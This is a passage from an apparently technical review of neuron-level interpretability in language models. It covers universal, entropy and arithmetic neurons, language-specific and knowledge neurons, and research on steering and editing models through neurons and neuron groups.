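Sparse probing can only find properties that researchers list in advance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) avoided this limit by looking for neurons that fire on the same inputs across independently trained models. They reasoned that such neurons probably represent something meaningful. They ran 100 million tokens through each of five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared every neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other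 four.

In a large enough set of neurons, some will correlate with a given neuron by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline, computed after randomly rotating each layer of the other model so that its coordinates were no longer neurons:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a rotated coordinate)

A neuron's excess correlation is the average correlation of its best matches minus that of its best rotated matches, so averages of 0.8 and 0.2 give an excess of 0.6. Neurons above 0.5 were called universal, and only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold doesn't follow from any principle.

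The share of universal neurons was 4.2% in GPT-2 small, which could mean that they become rarer as models grow. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the baseline could also produce this difference, if the best rotated match improves with model size faster than the best real match. But Pythia 160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, had only 1.3%, so size can't be the whole explanation.

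Universal neurons usually have negative inputs and occasionally very large positive ones, as expected of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests and sorted the neurons into families.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or word fragment | First two layers |
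| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | First three layers |
| Syntax | Plurals, negation, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | Topics or places, such as medicine or Japan | Not specified |

Some unigram neurons are alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

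In later layers, nearly all universal neurons have a recognisable effect on the prediction of the next token. Some promote a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others suppress a set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Promoting neurons become more common from the middle of the model onwards, but suppressing neurons outnumber them in the final layers. Suppressing neurons fire more often when the next token actually belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons moderate plausible but uncertain predictions. The researchers inferred these roles by multiplying the neurons' output weights by the vocabulary matrix U, not by intervening on the neurons.

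The researchers intervened on neurons that control attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. A head often directs most of its attention to the first token of a text, which effectively switches the head off because it copies almost nothing from that token. One neuron in layer 4 appeared to switch off a head in the next layer this way. When the researchers removed the neuron's positive contribution from that head's input, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew.

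*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) studied universal neurons as a group in five GPT-2 small models. More than 80% of these neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly raised the loss. These results show that the neurons matter but don't establish that their labels are correct.

### Entropy neurons

One of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium has almost no direct effect on any token's score. This is puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they are useful. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that such neurons change how confident the model is, and called them entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

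After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream, which roughly means dividing the vector by its size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U to get a score for each token, and turns the scores into probabilities. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the scores because U maps them to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, these directions make up about a dozen of the 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

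Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, and the model divides the vector by its length. The score for "cat" is then 10 times the first coordinate, the score for "dog" is 10 times the second, and the third has zero weight in U.

| | Neuron silent | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| After normalisation | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (0.31, 0.23, 0.92) |
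| Scores for "cat" and "dog" | 8.0 and 6.0 | 3.1 and 2.3 |
| Probability of "cat" | 88% | 68% |

The neuron adds 12 to a coordinate that no score depends on, so it would have no effect without the normalisation. But it makes the vector longer, and the normalisation then shrinks the other two coordinates, which brings the scores closer together. "Cat" is still the most likely token, but its probability is lower.

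To test how much a neuron's effect on the loss depends on the normalisation's divisor, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with its average, first letting the divisor change and then holding it at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

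The same mechanism accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where the neurons must also work in some other way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms the basic result in GPT-2 medium, where removing the three strongest of these neurons changed entropy far more than loss.

Stolfo and colleagues also studied when one of these neurons is active, by giving GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model can predict each token of the copy with high confidence, and the activation of several entropy neurons changed there. When the researchers held one of them, neuron 2378 of the last layer, at or below its average from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident. This slightly raises the loss when the model is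 right, but greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation almost back to its level in the first half, so these heads are part of what drives it.

Whether entropy neurons are found in other models depends on the rule used to select them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) searches only the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. It finds mostly the same entropy neurons before and after chat training, and concludes that they can't explain why this training changes a model's confidence. But *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller weights than other neurons. A search limited to large weights can miss such neurons, so the negative result applies only to the neurons that were searched.

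### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence by acting on the scores directly. A token-frequency neuron raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another and the neuron adds 0.1 × ln(frequency) to every score, the common token's probability doubles relative to the rare one's, since 1,000 to the power 0.1 is about 2. This can help when the model is unsure, because overall token frequencies are a reasonable fallback.

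To test the mechanism in Pythia 410M, the researchers ablated neurons while keeping the scores fixed along the direction that corresponds to token frequency. Keeping the scores fixed in this way greatly reduced the effect of five selected neurons on the loss.

When one of these neurons is more active, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the real frequencies. A description based only on which tokens the neuron promotes would miss this effect.

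### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Arithmetic is convenient for studying neurons because researchers can list every possible input and plot a neuron's activation on a grid of the two numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found the neurons with the largest effect on the answer by swapping activations between prompts. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on one type of calculation. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division used partly different neurons.

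Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it promotes 158 along with about 30 other answers. Another kind of neuron might fire whenever the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because no single rule determines the answer, but the rules combined usually do.

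To label the neurons systematically, they listed the prompts on which each neuron did most to promote the correct answer, and compared them with the prompts that fit each rule. If at least 60% overlapped, they assigned the rule to the neuron. This method classified 91% of the important neurons.

They then tested the labels in two ways. Setting all neurons with a given rule to zero lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts. In the second test, removing the neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt did far more damage than removing the same number whose rules did not. The second result is especially convincing because they could use the labels to predict which neurons a new calculation would depend on. Huang and colleagues' swapping test had mostly failed to show this for OpenAI's descriptions.

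The heuristics also help explain the model's mistakes. Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Estimates of how many neurons are involved in arithmetic vary widely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that about 1% of neurons are enough for an 80% success rate. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) assigns about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B to circuits for particular digits. These figures need not conflict, since a neuron's activation can carry information about a digit even if the answer hardly depends on that neuron.

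### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. To answer a question such as "What month is six months after August?", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

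The addition happens largely in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues located the small subspace of the residual stream that carries the sum, then selected the 28 neurons, out of 14,336 in that layer, whose output weights lie substantially within it. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, when the researchers kept only these neurons in the layer and when they removed only these neurons.

| Task | Unmodified model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed |
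|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to these tasks, but they are not the whole circuit, because all the other layers stayed intact.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to sums of 12, 22 and 32. Neurons with the same period write into a shared plane, and the direction of their combined output in that plane encodes the sum's position in the cycle, like the hand of a clock.

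For 18 + 4, the period-2 neurons indicate that the answer is even, and the period-5 neurons indicate that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. If every period has equal weight, the period-T neurons add cos(2π(s − 22)/T) to the support for a candidate answer s.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 21 or 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
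| 20 or 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 12 or 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 or 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The periods identify 22 only in combination, by ruling out every nearby number. Without period 2, the lead of 22 over 21 and 23 would shrink from 2.93 to 0.93. The real model behaves similarly. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

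The four periods can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. Longer periods could, but the neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive when the model calculated four hours after 18:00. Other parts of the model presumably supply the rough size of the answer. Keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mostly on large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues also suspect that their threshold, which they chose by eye, excluded some neurons with long periods.

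The gated design of Llama's neurons helps with the addition itself. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have gate weights that respond mainly to one of the two numbers and up weights that respond mainly to the other. For example, one neuron's gate weights respond to starting hours that are multiples of five, and its up weights respond to offsets such as six or eleven. The neuron multiplies the two results, so it responds to particular combinations of starting hour and offset.

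Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do not add by a robust algorithm, while Feucht and colleagues describe a general mechanism that the model reuses across tasks. The two groups may be describing much the same neurons, since a neuron with period 10 is also a heuristic about the last digit. But the shared planes and the reuse across months and hours suggest that the heuristics are more organized than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies, at least for addition in this layer. Arora and colleagues independently found neurons for the last digit, the parity and the tens digit of a sum in the chat version of the same model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match the 28 neurons.

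### How the researchers chose these neurons

Most of these neurons came from searches designed to find clear examples. A sparse probe picks the neuron that best matches a property from among thousands, so finding a clean French neuron reveals little about the others. Stolfo and colleagues similarly looked for neurons with extreme weights, and chose ones that earlier work had already identified.

The search for universal neurons comes closest to a count of interpretable neurons, but it counts only neurons that recur across models. A neuron with a clear meaning may not recur if another model divides the same concept between two neurons. Gurnee and colleagues treat the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does.

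The arithmetic studies chose neurons more neutrally, before trying to explain them. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, and Feucht and colleagues by where their outputs go. The 91% that Nikankin and colleagues classified is therefore a real success rate for the important neurons. However, they devised the categories after looking at the neurons, and a 60% overlap allows many exceptions. The rate also covers only 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, on a task whose inputs are unusually easy to describe.

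A neuron with a clear role in arithmetic, such as tracking the last digit of a sum, might also respond to something unrelated in a novel, just as the "prime factors" neuron also responds to German words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that Llama models rely on a shared set of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code, but all three are arithmetic, so this finding doesn't rule out responses to other kinds of text.

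Random samples are a better guide than case studies to how common interpretable neurons are. Ye and colleagues could interpret 14 neurons in a random sample of 50, though that check did not cover the neurons' effects on the model's output.

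## Steering and editing models through neurons

If a neuron's description is right and the model uses the neuron, changing its activation should change the output in a predictable way. Researchers have tried this to correct mistakes, choose the language of an answer and rewrite facts. Side effects matter as much as success, because editing a polysemantic neuron affects everything it contributes to.

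### Transluce's Monitor

Transluce released Monitor in October 2024, along with its descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the December 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presents Monitor as an interface for investigating puzzling behaviour. A user chats with Llama and selects part of the conversation. Monitor then retrieves the neurons that were unusually active there, or those that contributed most to a chosen word of the answer. It groups neurons with similar descriptions, so the user sees a few themes instead of hundreds of separate neurons. To steer the model, the user describes a concept in words, and Monitor finds the matching neurons and either sets them to zero or strengthens them.

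Llama often answers incorrectly when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. Transluce found that some of the neurons involved when Llama chose 9.11 had biblical descriptions. A plausible reason is that verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in a book of the Bible. When the researchers switched off these neurons, Llama compared such decimals more accurately.

Such an improvement is better evidence than a description alone because it shows that the neurons affect the answer, but not that "biblical" correctly describes what they do in this context. Choi and colleagues based their descriptions on the neurons' strongest activations, and the neurons may have been less active here. The same neurons might respond to section numbers or software versions, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8.

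A comparison of two kinds of question could further test the explanation. If the neurons make the model order numbers like Bible verses, switching them off should help it compare 9.8 with 9.11, where verse order conflicts with decimal order, and make little difference for 9.3 and 9.7, where the two orders agree. The edit might also worsen the model's answers on other subjects, which accuracy on decimals doesn't measure. Questions about the Bible would be the obvious ones to check.

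### Finding neurons for one language

A model's output language is easier to check than its reasons for a wrong answer, and many studies have tried to control it through neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most widely used way of finding the neurons. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They then divided each neuron's activation probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

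entropy = −Σ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

Here p′ₖ is the neuron's share for language k. The entropy is low if one or two languages account for most of the activity and highest if all languages have equal shares. These are the values for three invented neurons and seven languages.

| How often the neuron is active | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 60% of French tokens, 2% of tokens in each other language | 0.75 |
| 60% of Chinese and 60% of Japanese tokens, never in other languages | 0.69 |
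| 50% of tokens in every language | 1.95 |

The neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese has a lower entropy than the French one, so the method would rank it as more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that "language-specific" neurons can therefore belong to several languages. The score also depends on which languages the researchers include. A neuron for Romance languages would look specific to French if French were the only Romance language in the set.

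Entropy ignores how active a neuron is overall. A neuron that fires on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of others has the same entropy as the first neuron in the table. Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's activation probability to reach a minimum in at least one language, and they set that minimum at 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

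The method counted a gated neuron as active whenever its gate product was positive, regardless of its up product. A neuron that goes strongly positive on French and strongly negative on German would count as active on both, although it writes to the residual stream in opposite directions. The method can miss such neurons entirely.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues' method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. Only 836 belonged to English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. Most of the selected neurons were near the beginning or end of the model, with about 7,000 in the second layer alone and only about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th. They suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert it back.

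*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) searched for neurons that move a text's representation between a region specific to its language and a region shared across languages. Many of the neurons it found are not specific to any language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them.

### Switching languages off and on

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language to zero, then had the model answer questions in several languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Each row of the table shows which neurons they switched off, and each column shows the language of the questions.

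| Switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random neurons | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were turned off, but scores in other languages also fell substantially. Turning off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, almost as low as turning off the French neurons did. Chinese and Japanese also affected each other, and Tang and colleagues found that the two languages share about a quarter of their neurons. The effect extended to distant languages. Turning off the Chinese neurons lowered the French score by 0.63, while turning off random neurons left it unchanged.

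Tang and colleagues call the effect on other languages negligible based on perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts existing text. Generating a whole answer may be a harder test, because one badly chosen word can make everything after it worse.

In one example, the model lost its Simplified Chinese neurons and then answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English, so it had lost the script but kept much of the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which applies the entropy score to both neurons and SAE features, argues for this reading in its title. Tang and colleagues likewise attribute the overlap between Chinese and Japanese to shared characters.

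Activating the neurons worked better than removing them. The Llama 2 base model, which has no chat training, often answers in English when the question is in another language. Raising a language's neurons to their average activation on that language increased the share of answers in the right language from 70% to 96% on average across six languages, and from 40% to 99% for Indonesian. The quality scores rose slightly in every language except Vietnamese.

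Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, obtained similar results with a different way of selecting units. They gave each model 500 texts in each of six languages and ranked its units by how well their average activation separated one language from the rest. They took the top 1,000 units, which have high activations on that language, and the bottom 1,000, which have low activations on it, and fixed each at its median value for the language. The models then generated text without a prompt.

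| Model | Target language before | Target language after |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 35.7% |

After the edit, Llama 2 wrote French in only 7% of attempts. This may be because about 90% of its training text is English, while XGLM and BLOOM are multilingual models.

These units are not all neurons, however. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 of them in Llama 2 7B, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger count is 42,496 per layer, which equals 5 × 4,096 + 2 × 11,008, the combined output size of a layer's seven weight matrices. Apparently about half the units are coordinates of vectors such as the MLP output, and the rest are outputs of the gate and up projections before the model multiplies them together. Kojima and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that a small part of a layer can control language,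 but not that neurons are the best part to use.

The edit could also affect what the model wrote about. In the Spanish example, XGLM produced little more than a list of South American countries. A neuron that distinguishes Spanish text from other text may respond partly to topics that are common in Spanish text.

### Limits of language neurons

Most people use chat models and can ask for the language they want. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Kojima and colleagues' method in that situation. They explicitly instructed four chat models to use one of six languages when answering questions and summarizing news articles.

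The paper reports that the share of answers in the wrong language fell by 0.83% on average. The 48 results in its table average to a fall of about 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, in Japanese. BLOOMZ's wrong-language answers in Japanese fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on summaries. In Indonesian, the model's wrong-language summaries rose from 13% to 34%. Even the higher average is small, and the method's results vary too much to rely on it without testing each model and task.

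Xie and colleagues also compared the content of the answers before and after the edit, using an automatic score for how close each answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. On Japanese questions, the edit changed the language of 16% of Llama 3 8B's answers but noticeably changed the content score of 37%. Editing the selected units therefore affects more than language, since at least 21% of the answers changed in content while staying in the same language. About half of all the content changes were for the worse.

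They also found that the edit usually made words of the target language more likely, but not likely enough to overtake the model's first choice, which explains why the language so seldom changed. If the edit raises the probability of a Japanese word from 5% to 30% and lowers that of its English equivalent from 90% to 65%, a model that always picks the most likely word will still write English.

The same distinction helps explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report success rates of over 90% in steering models between languages. They selected MLP neurons with Tang and colleagues' method, in models from the Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLM families, and compared several ways of amplifying them. But they counted a success whenever the correct answer in the target language became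 any more likely relative to the same answer in the original language. The Japanese word in the example above would count, so these rates don't measure how often the model would change language.

Rahmanisa and colleagues also measured how amplification affects other abilities. They amplified either the neurons of the question's language or those of another language. The table gives the range of average changes in accuracy across six models, in percentage points.

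| Test | Same language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge (Include-lite) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| Resolving pronouns (XWinograd) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Some loss in the last column is natural, because the edit pushes the model away from the language of the question. The more informative middle column shows average gains of at most about one point from amplifying a language's neurons, although a few individual languages gained up to 10%. Amplification should have helped substantially if the models handled languages badly because those neurons were too weakly active.

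Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while replacing the activations of the test language's neurons with typical values. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, setting these neurons to their average activation raised Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu.

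The same edit could severely reduce performance on questions about a passage. The share of Chinese answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 56% to 10%, even though the edit only set the neurons to their average values for Chinese text. A score that gives credit for partial matches fell much less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so Llama often still produced roughly the right words without giving the exact answer. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the neurons also carry information about the task, and that fixing them at any constant value erases it.

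With a different selection method, which picked neurons that are often far above their usual activation, the exact-match score for Chinese rose from 56% to 61%. The two methods selected largely different neurons, which casts some doubt on the idea that a language has one identifiable set. Training only the language neurons didn't help, and gave about the same results as training random ones.

Mondal and colleagues also question whether setting a neuron to zero switches it off, because setting neurons to the tenth percentile of their activations often did more harm than setting them to zero. I doubt this follows, since a neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream. A neuron held at a negative value adds something it would not normally add, which could cause the extra harm.

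Language neurons are therefore useful for nudging a base model toward a language when the prompt doesn't specify one. They give much less control over a chat model, and there is little evidence that they can improve a model's ability in a language.

### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that individual facts have neurons too. They worked with BERT and sentences in which the model fills a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To find the neurons behind the answer, they estimated how much each neuron contributes to the probability of "Dublin":

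attribution = a × (average slope of the probability as the activation rises from 0 to a)

where a is the neuron's real activation. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.1 to the probability on average, its attribution is 0.2. Averaging over the whole range matters because the slope at the real activation can be almost flat when the model is already confident. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons with high attributions across several wordings of the same fact, to exclude those that respond to a particular phrase, and called them knowledge neurons.

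Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and adding the new answer's vector. Their results encouraged the idea that MLP layers work like a memory in which one can look up and replace single facts.

Niu and colleagues challenged this idea in 2024, in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same search to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and found neurons there too. This choice depends on a grammatical rule rather than a fact about the world, so the search evidently finds neurons that favour one word over another in a certain kind of sentence, whether or not a fact is the reason.

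They also objected that the edits are too weak. Changing the neurons often shifts the probabilities without changing the model's answer, a problem that Xie and colleagues later found with language neurons. An edit should also change the answers to related questions. If someone edits a model to say that the capital of Ireland is Cork, it should also complete "Cork is the capital of" with "Ireland" and give the same answer when the question uses a synonym. Niu and colleagues found that editing methods of this family, including one that rewrites a whole MLP weight matrix rather than a few neurons, did poorly on such tests.

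These objections challenge the description of neurons as storing "knowledge" more than the use of neurons to interpret models. Niu and colleagues accept that MLP weights may store complex patterns with recognisable grammatical or semantic content. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" after phrases about Ireland can help explain an answer, even if changing that neuron won't make the model's answers consistently reflect a new fact.

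### Changing a city's country but not its continent

A stricter test of side effects is whether an edit can change one fact without changing a closely related one. RAVEL, the benchmark from the comparison of interpretability scores, can test this with a city's country and continent. If a set of units represents the country, setting those units to their values for Tokyo should make the model say that Toronto is in Japan but still in North America.

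Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried this with 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. They compared neurons with features from four SAEs and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples of successful edits to learn a rotation of the space that separates the two facts. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For each kind of unit, they trained a mask that selects which units to swap. The table gives layer 1 results, in per cent, for edits meant to change only the country.

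| Units | Country changes correctly | Continent stays correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Three other SAEs | 49–86 | 24–36 | 43–59 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |

Only OpenAI's SAE matched the coordinates, in this layer and later ones, and none came close to DAS. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons at separating the two facts.

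I think the comparison shows less than that, because the coordinates may not have separated the facts. The mask for changing the country swapped 89% of the coordinates, which practically replaces one city with the other. The mask for changing the continent while keeping the country swapped only 12%. The country stayed the same in 97% of cases, and the continent was correct in 48%. We would see about the same numbers if nearly half of the test pairs shared a continent, because copying everything or nothing would give the right continent in those pairs. OpenAI's SAE shows a similar pattern. If so, a score of about 70 is close to what one gets without separating the facts, and the tie reflects failure on both sides. DAS shows that the information could be separated.

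SAEs can also remove knowledge before anyone edits a feature, because they replace the original vector with a reconstruction. Working with the coordinates doesn't have this side effect. In layer 1, GPT-2 kept about 95% of its knowledge of the cities with OpenAI's SAE, about half with another, and almost none with one of Apollo's SAEs.

Ye and colleagues ran RAVEL on Llama and found that edits to real MLP neurons rarely changed the intended fact. Their results for Gemma were similar. The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

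| Model | Units | Other facts unchanged | Intended fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Neurons | 95.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE features | 98.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder features | 94.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 95.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | 99.3 | 0.2 |

With success rates this low, the small differences between neurons and dictionary features don't matter in practice. The gap from the 96% in GPT-2 probably comes from where the researchers intervened. The residual stream contains everything earlier layers have added about a city, so swapping most of it replaces the city. An edit to one MLP layer changes only what that layer adds, so the rest of the stream still represents the original city.

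Editing a few neurons in one layer is therefore unlikely to rewrite a fact, at least if the model has stored the fact redundantly. Editing neurons in many layers together might still work.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) extends the comparison to other tasks. One part of it tests whether a method can locate a variable that a correct solution would use, such as the carried digit in an addition. Researchers swap the candidate units between prompts and check whether the output changes as it should if those units encode the variable. DAS again did best, and SAE features did no better than "neurons", which here too means the coordinates of a hidden vector. Both this result and Chaudhary and Geiger's show that training a dictionary doesn't automatically yield better units for interventions, but neither is evidence that MLP neurons work well.

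### Groups of neurons

Single neurons are often too weak or too mixed to steer a model, but neurons that are active together may do better. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. They collect a layer's activations on many tokens into a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

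A ≈ Z × Y

Each column of Z is a pattern of neuron activations, which can include negative values. Y contains the strength of each pattern on each token. These strengths can't be negative, so the patterns have to add up to the observed activations without subtracting any. Shafran and colleagues also keep only the largest entries of each pattern, which limits the number of neurons it involves.

In the two-neuron layer from the first section, the three patterns would ideally be those of A, B and C. A researcher can then remove C by subtracting its whole pattern (0.7, 0.7), which leaves (0, 0), whereas zeroing neuron 1 alone turned C into B.

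Shafran and colleagues tested 100 patterns per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They had each model continue the words "I think that" while they amplified a pattern at seven strengths, in both directions, and generated eight texts each time. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2 how well the texts expressed the described concept and how fluent they were. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so a method scored poorly if it expressed the concept but made the text much less fluent. For example, a concept rating of 2 and a fluency rating of 0.5 give a score of 0.8.

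The neuron groups scored higher than SAE features in every layer tested. They often equalled or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. In early layers, all methods tended to produce text that expressed the concept strongly but was less fluent, presumably because every later layer builds on the altered activations.

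The large public SAEs may have had a disadvantage, since a random feature out of thousands is likely to be narrower than one of only 100 patterns, and a narrow concept is harder to recognise in a short text. But the groups also beat SAEs with the same number of features, trained on the same activations. That comparison is fairer, although an SAE with 100 features is far smaller than researchers normally use. The score takes the best result over all strengths and directions for each feature, so it measures how well steering can work after some tuning, not on the first try.

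The result supports working with neuron activations, but in groups rather than one neuron at a time. Each pattern is a learned feature, and Z is a small dictionary whose entries are lists of neurons. Its advantage over an ordinary SAE of the MLP output is that it shows which neurons make up a feature and which of them also belong to other features.

Shafran and colleagues used this to study how groups overlap. In GPT-2 Large, the patterns for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. They amplified the core and each day's own neurons separately, again after "I think that", and measured how the scores of the day names changed. These are the results for three days and the core.

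| Amplified neurons | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.6 |
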